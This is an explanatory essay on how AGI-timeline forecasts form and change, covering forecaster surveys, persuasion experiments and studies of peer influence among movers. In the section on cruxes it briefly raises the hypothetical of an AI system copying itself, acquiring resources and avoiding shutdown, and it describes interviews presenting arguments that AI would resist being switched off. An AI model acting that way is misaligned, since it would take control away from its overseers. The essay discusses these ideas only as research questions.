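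One of the panel's most quoted results needed a correction. FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had come closest to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which FRI first reported as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. A reader objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

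The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to say it happened if it didn't. Her best guess for the share of votes is then about 22%, more than double the chance she gives rapid progress. FRI changed the wording in both the post and the report, but we can't recover the experts' own probabilities from their answers. The 23% therefore isn't comparable to the 14% chance of rapid progress that economists gave in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

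The panel's main advantage is that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can ask the same people a question again. In summer 2025 it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a 10-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. FRI repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys.

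The experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by 0.07. Of the 264 panel members, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Surveying different people each time might have shown the same small rise, but it would not have shown that about a quarter of the panel had moved by more than a point, some up and some down.

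These figures give a rough idea of how much informed people's views change in nine months, wherever they live. An engineer whose answer went from 6 to 9 in her first nine months in San Francisco would stand out. However, the scale measures impact, so someone could move their AGI forecast ten years earlier while barely changing their answer about 2040.

FRI asked about AGI dates in the 2026 wave, but it reported change over time only for the impact question. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

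A period effect may also have occurred within the 2026 wave. FRI asked panellists to forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panellists who answered in April could not have known this, so their forecasts may have differed from later ones only because of when they replied.

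Some panellists also drop out or skip waves. The 264 people in the comparison are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters whom FRI listed at launch. Industry experts had the lowest response rate by the second wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 57 industry experts, 75% of the 76 listed at launch, and from 60 economists, 88% of the 68 listed. If the missing industry experts were busy building new models, the panel may have lost some of the people whose beliefs were changing fastest.

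### Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus

LEAP doesn't report where its members live, but a few well-known Bay Area forecasters have published dated forecasts over several years. Daniel Kokotajlo has the longest record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him a year later. He could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where he works with the superforecaster Eli Lifland.

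His early forecast is a rare record of what someone believed before joining a San Francisco lab. It fits the selection explanation, because he was already thinking in detail about rapid AI progress. But his public record has a gap for his years at OpenAI, when its influence on him and his access to its unreleased models would have been greatest.

In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, though readers often took it as the team's forecast at publication. In January 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction to news reports about their changing views. According to Longterm Wiki's summary,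 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), their estimates had shifted gradually rather than dramatically.

Their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened in early 2026. The milestone in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Metaculus forecasts in the table come from two questions that define AGI differently. Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* is easier to satisfy than Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which includes the car assembly task. The July 2026 dates come from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July.

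| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 (about January 2026) | mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Automated coder, Lifland | early 2032 (about January 2026) | mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | December 2026 (December 2024) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | June 2033 (October 2025) | October 2032 (July 2026) |

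The rows cover different periods, so they don't show that Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are surrounded by believers, became more convinced while an online crowd became less so. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later at some point between December 2024 and July 2026. That period includes all of 2025, when Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines were also getting longer. The stricter question has a starting date closer to theirs, and its median moved earlier, as theirs did.

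The date for weakly general AI also moved later partly because time passed. The median was two years away in December 2024 and still about two years away in July 2026. A forecaster who always gives the system just under a 3% chance of arriving in the next month will always have a median two years ahead. Each month without the system moves that date a month later, although the forecaster is no more sceptical. The same happens when people in San Francisco keep saying "about two years", and a researcher who recorded only dates would think their timelines were lengthening.

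The people behind the Metaculus median also change. The question had 1,554 forecasters in the earlier copy and about 1,800 in the later one, so new forecasters may have moved the median without anyone revising a forecast. The same selection problem arises in a city whose residents come and go.

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions, whereas a change in a Metaculus median comes with no explanation. Most of the evidence behind its April revision was public. METR had released new measurements, recent models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024, and Anthropic's revenue from its coding tool had grown quickly. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Anybody in Toronto or Zurich could have made the same observations and revised their forecast.

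One social reason was that some AI company researchers whom the forecasters respected were still predicting, publicly and in private conversation, that AI would automate AI research even sooner than the forecasters expected. The forecasters gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers had longer timelines. But they argued that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is weak evidence for it. People in Zurich mostly do not have such private conversations, and the forecasters may have underestimated how much these conversations influenced their own views.

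Deference made a timeline longer in the August revision. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, was 2, and thought that an uplift of 20 would correspond to an automated coder. A simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, so it needs about 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would put the automated coder 15 months away. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought progress was slower. This lengthened the wait in the simple model by half a year, to 21 months.

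He also expected Anthropic's staff to exaggerate how much AI helps them, but he reasoned that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration was growing. For the same reason, repeated answers from one person are more useful than a single answer. The weakness in this reasoning is that a company's enthusiasm can grow, especially in months when it releases a much better model.

These forecasts neither prove nor refute local influence. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, data and an office culture, and their medians moved by similar amounts at the same time, so their forecasts are little more than one observation. Their longer timelines in 2025 count against the idea that living in the Bay Area steadily pushes people towards earlier dates, but a local group can also spread doubts. Even if the Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts had moved by the same amount at the same time,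 local influence could still have created the gap between them years earlier. It would also be hard to tell which group was influencing the other, since Metaculus forecasters can read what the AI Futures Project publishes.

### Accuracy as a test of inside knowledge

If AI workers expect AGI soon because they have seen better evidence, they should also predict other AI developments better than outsiders do. Copying their colleagues would not give them this advantage unless those colleagues were better informed. Nobody has tested this by scoring lab staff and comparable outsiders on the same questions. Such a test would be difficult because rules like those that kept Kokotajlo quiet at OpenAI may prevent the people with the most access from publishing forecasts while they have it.

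The scenario *AI 2027* offers an indirect check, since its lead author was a former insider and it contains many dated predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.

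The forecasters graded their own scenario, and the result depends on how they combine its predictions. Averaging by category puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, while averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%. They preferred to average by category because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%, but they had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so faster progress does not explain all of the increase. By all of these estimates, an insider's scenario was too fast, as one would expect if people in the Bay Area exaggerate the speed of AI progress.

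LEAP's experts made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked them how well the best AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the jump was less dramatic than it looked, because the set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were still too cautious, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence of how cautious they were.

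In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI developments and about nuclear, climate and other risks. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the domain experts had given a 24.6% chance to what happened on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. This gap suggests that knowledge of the field helped, although the experts were not necessarily lab staff. The four results are closer to one success than to four separate ones, because fast progress in language models raised all of the scores together. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have done better, whether or not they knew why it was coming. Across all 38 questions with known answers,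 experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes closest to testing short timelines directly. It describes a survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited through X and its newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, the demanding milestone in the AI Impacts surveys, by 2030. On benchmarks related to AI research, this half averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better and the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

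The group with short timelines did not score better here, as it should have if short timelines came from better knowledge of AI. But 90% of the forecasters expected the milestone by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people with short timelines and people with slightly longer ones. It doesn't show how either group would fare against someone who expects AGI in 2070. Epoch AI also does not separate lab staff from the rest. Ajeya Cotra, whom many forum users deferred to in 2022, came third.

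Even if insiders were clearly better at forecasting benchmarks, that would be weak evidence about AGI dates, because people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland had a median of around 2031. One crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. Two people like them could both have predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and both been about right, since the actual score was 40.7%.

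Benchmarks also tend to consist of tidy tasks. RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, has seven machine learning problems with clear goals and quick feedback, while real research at an AI company can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel. The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it turned out to be $30.4 billion. Even enthusiasts were too cautious about revenue, which may be a better measure than test scores of how useful AI is at work.

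If someone with short timelines gives a high benchmark score next year a 70% chance and someone with long timelines gives it 60%, a high score should raise an outsider's probability of short timelines from 10% to about 11%. Forecasts about AGI itself are a better test but take longer to resolve. In the 2022 tournament, FRI also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

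## Experiments in which people discuss AI forecasts

Repeated surveys can show that someone's forecast changed, but they rarely show why. Experimenters can get closer to the reason by arranging a discussion and recording people's views before and after it. If arguing with people who expect AGI soon leads others to expect it sooner, researchers should be able to observe the change when people who disagree discuss the question for weeks.

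### The persuasion tournament

FRI designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, so that participants would try to change each other's minds. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with a team from their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone with good evidence had a reason to share it.

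The two sides did not come together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that after four months of discussion neither had materially moved the other's views. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI timeline forecasts with FRI, noted that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. Their median forecasts at the end were:

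| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass as human for two hours while a questioner tried to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. This standard is easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, but the groups' forecasts still ended up 14 years apart. The expert figures come from only nine AI experts who gave a date and five who answered the question about Bostrom.

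Some participants in the tournament deferred to people who were not taking part. Hadshar quotes one team, which suggested in its summary that without strong arguments to the contrary it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question for a long time, and named Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd. The same team thought its members disagreed mainly because some extrapolated from the latest models, while others remembered 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had failed.

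Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed all the evidence impartially, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, where they won't soon be proven wrong. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants saw. Someone who wrongly thinks that others agree has little reason to reconsider, and a person surrounded by like-minded colleagues could easily make that mistake.

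When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts, it found that the superforecasters, who had held to their views, had underestimated AI progress even more than the domain experts had, so moving halfway towards the experts would have made their forecasts more accurate. A group's resistance to persuasion is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders should trust it.

Changing the question seems to have affected forecasts more than months of argument did. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world about as much. Their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. In the tournament, the roughly 30 superforecasters who answered the question about Bostrom had given a 20.5% chance that he would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Some of the difference may reflect who answered,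 but most of it probably reflects the stricter definition.

### Sceptics and worried researchers

In July 2023 Scott Alexander suggested that the deadlock arose because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. A smaller, more intensive project that FRI had run that April and May helps to test his explanation. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), the researchers chose its 22 participants for their disagreement about AI risk.

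Eleven participants were sceptics who had forecast in the tournament that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

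The participants debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for evidence that might settle the disagreement. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum.

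Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did much more of the work and most of the extra reading, but their forecasts barely changed. Five raised their forecast, four lowered it, and one changed it to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups' medians.

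Even that overstates the effect of the discussions. Three of the six said they had lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, and regulators were starting to react, so these changes seem to reflect events at the time. Only one of the six gave a reason that resembles an argument from the project, which was that they better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that made the same forecasts without the discussions, so they could not separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news.

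Members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. The groups differed in what they counted as evidence. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to long chains of reasoning. These habits are plausible examples of a latent trait. A person who finds the concerned group's reasoning convincing may be more likely both to join an AI safety group in Berkeley and to expect AGI soon, whoever their colleagues are.

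#### What would change their minds

The participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts and would mostly be known by 2030. The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory. If nobody found this by 2030, the concerned participants would become a little less worried, because several years would have passed without the danger appearing.

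Either answer would leave most of the disagreement in place. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. In a typical good crux, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives a different event the same 20% chance, and would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The two would look for different evidence, and in most cases one side's evidence would not persuade the other.

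Colleagues at an AI lab constantly discuss benchmark scores and the economic effects of AI, but neither subject was a strong crux. People who have made up their minds about AI risk may therefore hear a lot of this talk without changing their views much.

However, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggested that participants might want to agree with people they respect, or might infer that people they trust would only have changed their minds because of surprising new information. FRI considered the second explanation more likely but could not test it. In either case, participants expected to move toward their peers' views, although eight weeks with their opponents had hardly changed their minds.

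#### A disagreement about time

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, compared with 88% for the median concerned participant. The groups also gave similar chances, 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants, to AI causing at least one of several terrible outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the human population. The concerned participants put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly.

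The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed most strikingly about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. One reader asked whether this would include a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that serve them faithfully. If participants pictured different events, that explains some of the 405-year gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked only whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so their results can't show whether anybody moved an AGI date from, say, 2050 to 2035 during the project.

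### What a single conversation can do

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, then asked the researchers what they thought. Gates also asked many of them whether the interview had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said it had, though Gates warned that the way the question came up had inflated this share.

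Gates wrote to the researchers again five to six months later, and 82 of the 86 contacted replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. People who had reported a change of mind on the day of the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Researchers' AGI timelines and sympathy for the arguments did not predict who would be affected, although there were hints that people new to the subject were more likely to be affected.

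An hour-long interview seems to have had a lasting effect on the beliefs of about half of these researchers, while eight weeks of debate did not change the sceptics' views. The two results are hard to compare, because "a lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean anything from taking AI risk seriously for the first time to thinking about it occasionally. Gates did not ask how much the researchers' beliefs had changed, or specifically about their beliefs on when AGI will arrive. The interviewer was also the person who asked them whether the interview had affected their beliefs.

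Surveys of researchers in other fields who have worked with their opponents face the same difficulty. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of such researchers said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. If FRI had asked its 22 participants only whether they had changed their forecasts, 15 could truthfully have said yes, including four sceptics who moved further from the other side.

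*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both polls.

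The poll asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people moving up and six moving down. The movement depended heavily on how much people had already heard:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
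| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why people who knew little moved further. Their confidence also rose more, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. If influence works the same way in San Francisco, it should mostly affect people like Marcus, who arrived with no firm view, and hardly affect Lena, who had thought about AGI for years.

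This study is weaker evidence than its clear gradient suggests. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them were alarmed before it started. People who have just heard an hour of argument may also give the answer the speaker seems to want, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares did not poll the audience again later, so the 12-point change could have faded within a week. They also asked how dangerous AGI would be, not when it would arrive, and a listener could easily become more afraid of AGI without expecting it sooner.

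### Estimates without arguments

Colleagues often hear each other's predicted dates for AGI without the reasons. Jan Lorenz and coauthors tested the effect of seeing other people's estimates alone in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They estimated each quantity five times and earned more for more accurate answers. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the average answer of their group of twelve, and some saw each group member's answer.

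Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates, but the group's combined estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The truth was often near the edge of the narrower range or outside it. The students also became more confident, although they had learned only the guesses of other students who knew no more than they did. Unlike people in an information cascade, who see only others' choices, these students saw actual estimates, but they still lost some of the variety that makes a crowd's average useful.

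Whether that happens depends on who listens to whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a similar experiment in online networks and found that group averages improved when everyone had the same number of connections. People whose first guesses were badly wrong tended to revise them more, which pulled the average towards the truth. In networks where one person was connected to everybody, the group drifted towards that person's guess, whether or not it was good. Discussion of AI timelines around San Francisco may be more like these centralized networks, since forum users in 2022 named the same few forecasters when Sam Clarke asked whom they trusted.

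The students in Lorenz's experiment had no stake in the length of a border, and none of them came with a strong opinion or an argument. An AI engineer knows more about AI than they knew about Swiss geography, so she would probably copy other people's estimates less. But she can't look up when AGI will arrive, so she has more reason to rely on those estimates and fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

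### From paid opponents to colleagues

FRI chose 22 participants who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well. Such people may be the hardest to persuade. Many had already spent months on these questions, and each represented one camp, which may have made it awkward to change sides. Someone who takes a job at an AI company without having thought about AGI is more like the newcomers in the Harvard audience.

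Throughout the project, each sceptic also had ten other sceptics on the same forum, whose views mostly did not change, and participants had said that their peers' views mattered to them. Marcus has no such group. If he follows the people he respects, as FRI's participants expected to do, he will move towards their current forecast of AGI in 2028. The project tested whether opponents can persuade each other, so its small shifts are weak evidence about how one doubter's views would change among many believers.

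The length of a study could matter as well. Suppose that Marcus, who starts at 2055, moves 2% of the remaining distance towards his colleagues' date of 2028 every week. After eight weeks he says 2051, and a researcher would conclude that discussion had little effect. After a year he says 2037, and after two years 2031. If he instead hears everything persuasive his colleagues have to offer in the first eight weeks, he would stay at 2051, and the researcher would be right. Researchers who measure people only at the start and after eight weeks can't tell these cases apart.

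The superforecasters among FRI's sceptics are some evidence for the second case. After four months in the tournament and eight more weeks of concentrated debate, their group's median was still close to 0.1%. If repeated exposure to the arguments gradually changed people's minds, they should have moved more. This evidence is limited because they heard the arguments from opponents in scheduled debates, then went home each evening to people who mostly did not accept them.

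Colleagues can also put pressure on someone in ways that opponents on a video call can't. FRI's participants could disagree for two months and lose nothing, while an employee's friendships, promotions and sense of belonging may all depend on people who expect AGI soon. That pressure might change what Marcus says at lunch long before it changes what he would bet on. He might still answer 2050 in an anonymous survey with money at stake, but say 2029 when interviewed alongside his team.

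## What studies of movers and assigned peers have found

The experiments on AI forecasts lasted weeks or months, but Marcus will spend years among his colleagues. Other studies have followed people through years in new surroundings, although they measured voting, grades, drug use and political attitudes instead of AGI timelines. They show how to remove selection from a comparison and how much influence remains afterward.

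### Voters who cross state lines

Voter turnout varies widely between US states. In the voter records used in *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (Cantoni and Pons, 2022), it averaged 57.8% in Minnesota and 33.8% in Mississippi over the six general elections from 2008 to 2018. The gap may exist because Minnesotans would be more likely to vote wherever they lived, or because Minnesota makes voting easier and more worthwhile.

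When people move between states, they keep their upbringing and education while their surroundings change. The part of the turnout gap between two states that movers close is the place share, and the rest is the person share. Cantoni and Pons estimate that the place share is about 37%. Turnout is 24 points higher in Minnesota than in Mississippi, so moving from Mississippi to Minnesota would raise a woman's chance of voting by about 9 points.

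Moving also disrupts voting, because newcomers have to register again. The researchers handle this by comparing people who move to higher-turnout states with people who move to lower-turnout states. Suppose that any move lowers turnout by 5 points. Turnout then falls by 1.3 points among people whose new state has turnout 10 points higher than their old one, and by 8.7 points among people whose new state has turnout 10 points lower. The difference between the two groups is 7.4 points, which is again 37% of the 20-point difference in how much their state's turnout changed.

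The full model treats a person's chance of voting as the sum of four parts: one for the voter, one for the state, one for the election and one for how long before or after a move the election falls. The part for the election absorbs period effects. For any two states,

place share = (state part of A − state part of B) / (average turnout in A − average turnout in B)

Cantoni and Pons estimated these parts from about 1.5 billion records, including those of 14.3 million people who changed state exactly once. They then did the same for people who moved between counties in the same state. The state comparisons below are between the higher and lower halves of states for turnout and registration, and between the top 15 and bottom 15 for party affiliation, which only 30 states record.

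| Outcome | Gap between high and low states (points) | Place share, states | Place share, counties within a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | 7.2 | 37% | 6–12% |
| Registered to vote | 6.9 | 32% | 7–11% |
| Affiliated with either major party | 15.7 | 44% | 23–37% |
| Affiliated with the Democrats | 14.2 | 29% | 20–22% |
| Affiliated with the Republicans | 11.1 | 22% | 17–18% |

Party affiliation is the closest of these to a belief, but people also affiliate for practical reasons, such as being allowed to vote in a party's primary. The changes were only slightly smaller when people moved between states with identical primary rules. Among people registered with one of the two major parties, Cantoni and Pons could only give a range for how much place affected which one they chose, 24–60% for the Democrats and 15–68% for the Republicans.

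#### What the design assumes

Movers voted more than people who stayed put (52% against 42%), and committed Democrats may prefer Democratic states, but these kinds of selection do not bias the estimates because the model compares each mover with her own past. Lena would not bias them either, since she expected AGI by 2030 both before and after she moved.

The design fails if people's views are already changing and they choose where to go accordingly. An engineer in Toronto might shorten his timeline from 2045 to 2030 because of what he reads there, and then move to San Francisco. Comparing his forecasts from before he started reading and after he arrived would wrongly attribute the 15-year change to the city. If the change was gradual, yearly forecasts would reveal it. Cantoni and Pons looked for such trends before people moved and found none for turnout, but a small one for Republican affiliation,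 as if voters who were becoming more Republican were slightly more likely to choose Republican states. They had no direct test for a sudden change of mind in the same period as the move.

A place share also includes the effects of everything that differs between places. In the three invented worlds, it would be zero in World A, where believers moved to San Francisco, and 100% in both World B, where colleagues persuaded the newcomers, and World C, where unreleased models did. Cantoni and Pons used timing to help work out which local factors mattered. Movers' turnout closed about 40% of the gap by the first election after the move and got no closer later, whereas the influence of neighbours would probably take longer to build up. The place share for turnout was also small between counties in the same state, which have the same voting rules but different residents. Both results suggest that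 the local factors that mattered were voting rules and close elections. Party affiliation changed more gradually, and counties mattered almost as much as states, so the researchers think that peers contribute more to it. This evidence is indirect, because a local newspaper or a declining local industry could also change people's politics slowly.

Place shares depend on who moves and on which outcome researchers measure. When Cantoni and Pons reweighted the movers to resemble the wider population in age, gender and race, the place share for turnout fell from 37% to 27%. The place share for turnout was 47% among people under 30 and 17% among people 60 or older, which fits the idea that young adults are easier to influence. For Republican affiliation, the place share was lower in the youngest group (17%) than in the oldest (31%).

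A place share also can't be read as the percentage of people a place has influenced, because it can be negative. Among people aged 60 or older, the place share for registration was about −36%. Differences in people's own inclination to register would have produced a gap of 7.6 points between the states with higher and lower registration, but the effects of the states themselves reduced it to 5.5 points.

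### Donors in like-minded neighbourhoods

Perez-Truglia (2018), in *Political Conformity*, asked whether people become more politically active when their neighbours agree with them. He identified 45,000 people who had donated to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and moved either before or after the 2012 election cycle. Living in an area with more Democrats led them to give more to Obama, and he considered the effect economically significant.

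The two groups of movers make selection easier to detect. People who moved to a Democratic area after the 2012 cycle had chosen that kind of area, but their future neighbours could not have influenced their 2012 donations. If future neighbours predicted these donations as well as current neighbours predicted other people's, selection would be the likely explanation.

All 45,000 people had already supported Obama, so the study gives evidence on how readily people act on a view they hold, but little on whether neighbours change anyone's mind. *Partisan Interactions* (Perez-Truglia and Cruces, 2017) comes closer to explaining why neighbours matter. During the 2012 campaign, the researchers sent 92,000 donors letters whose content varied at random. When a letter made a donor's contributions more visible to the neighbours, supporters of the locally dominant party gave more afterwards and supporters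 of the other party gave less. The letters contained no new arguments about the candidates. Marcus might change what he says at lunch for similar reasons.

UCLA Anderson Review, which summarised both studies, noted that neighbours may matter less to people than friends, relatives and co-workers do. It reported that the researchers suspected these closer ties could have larger effects, which neither study measured.

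### Randomly assigned roommates

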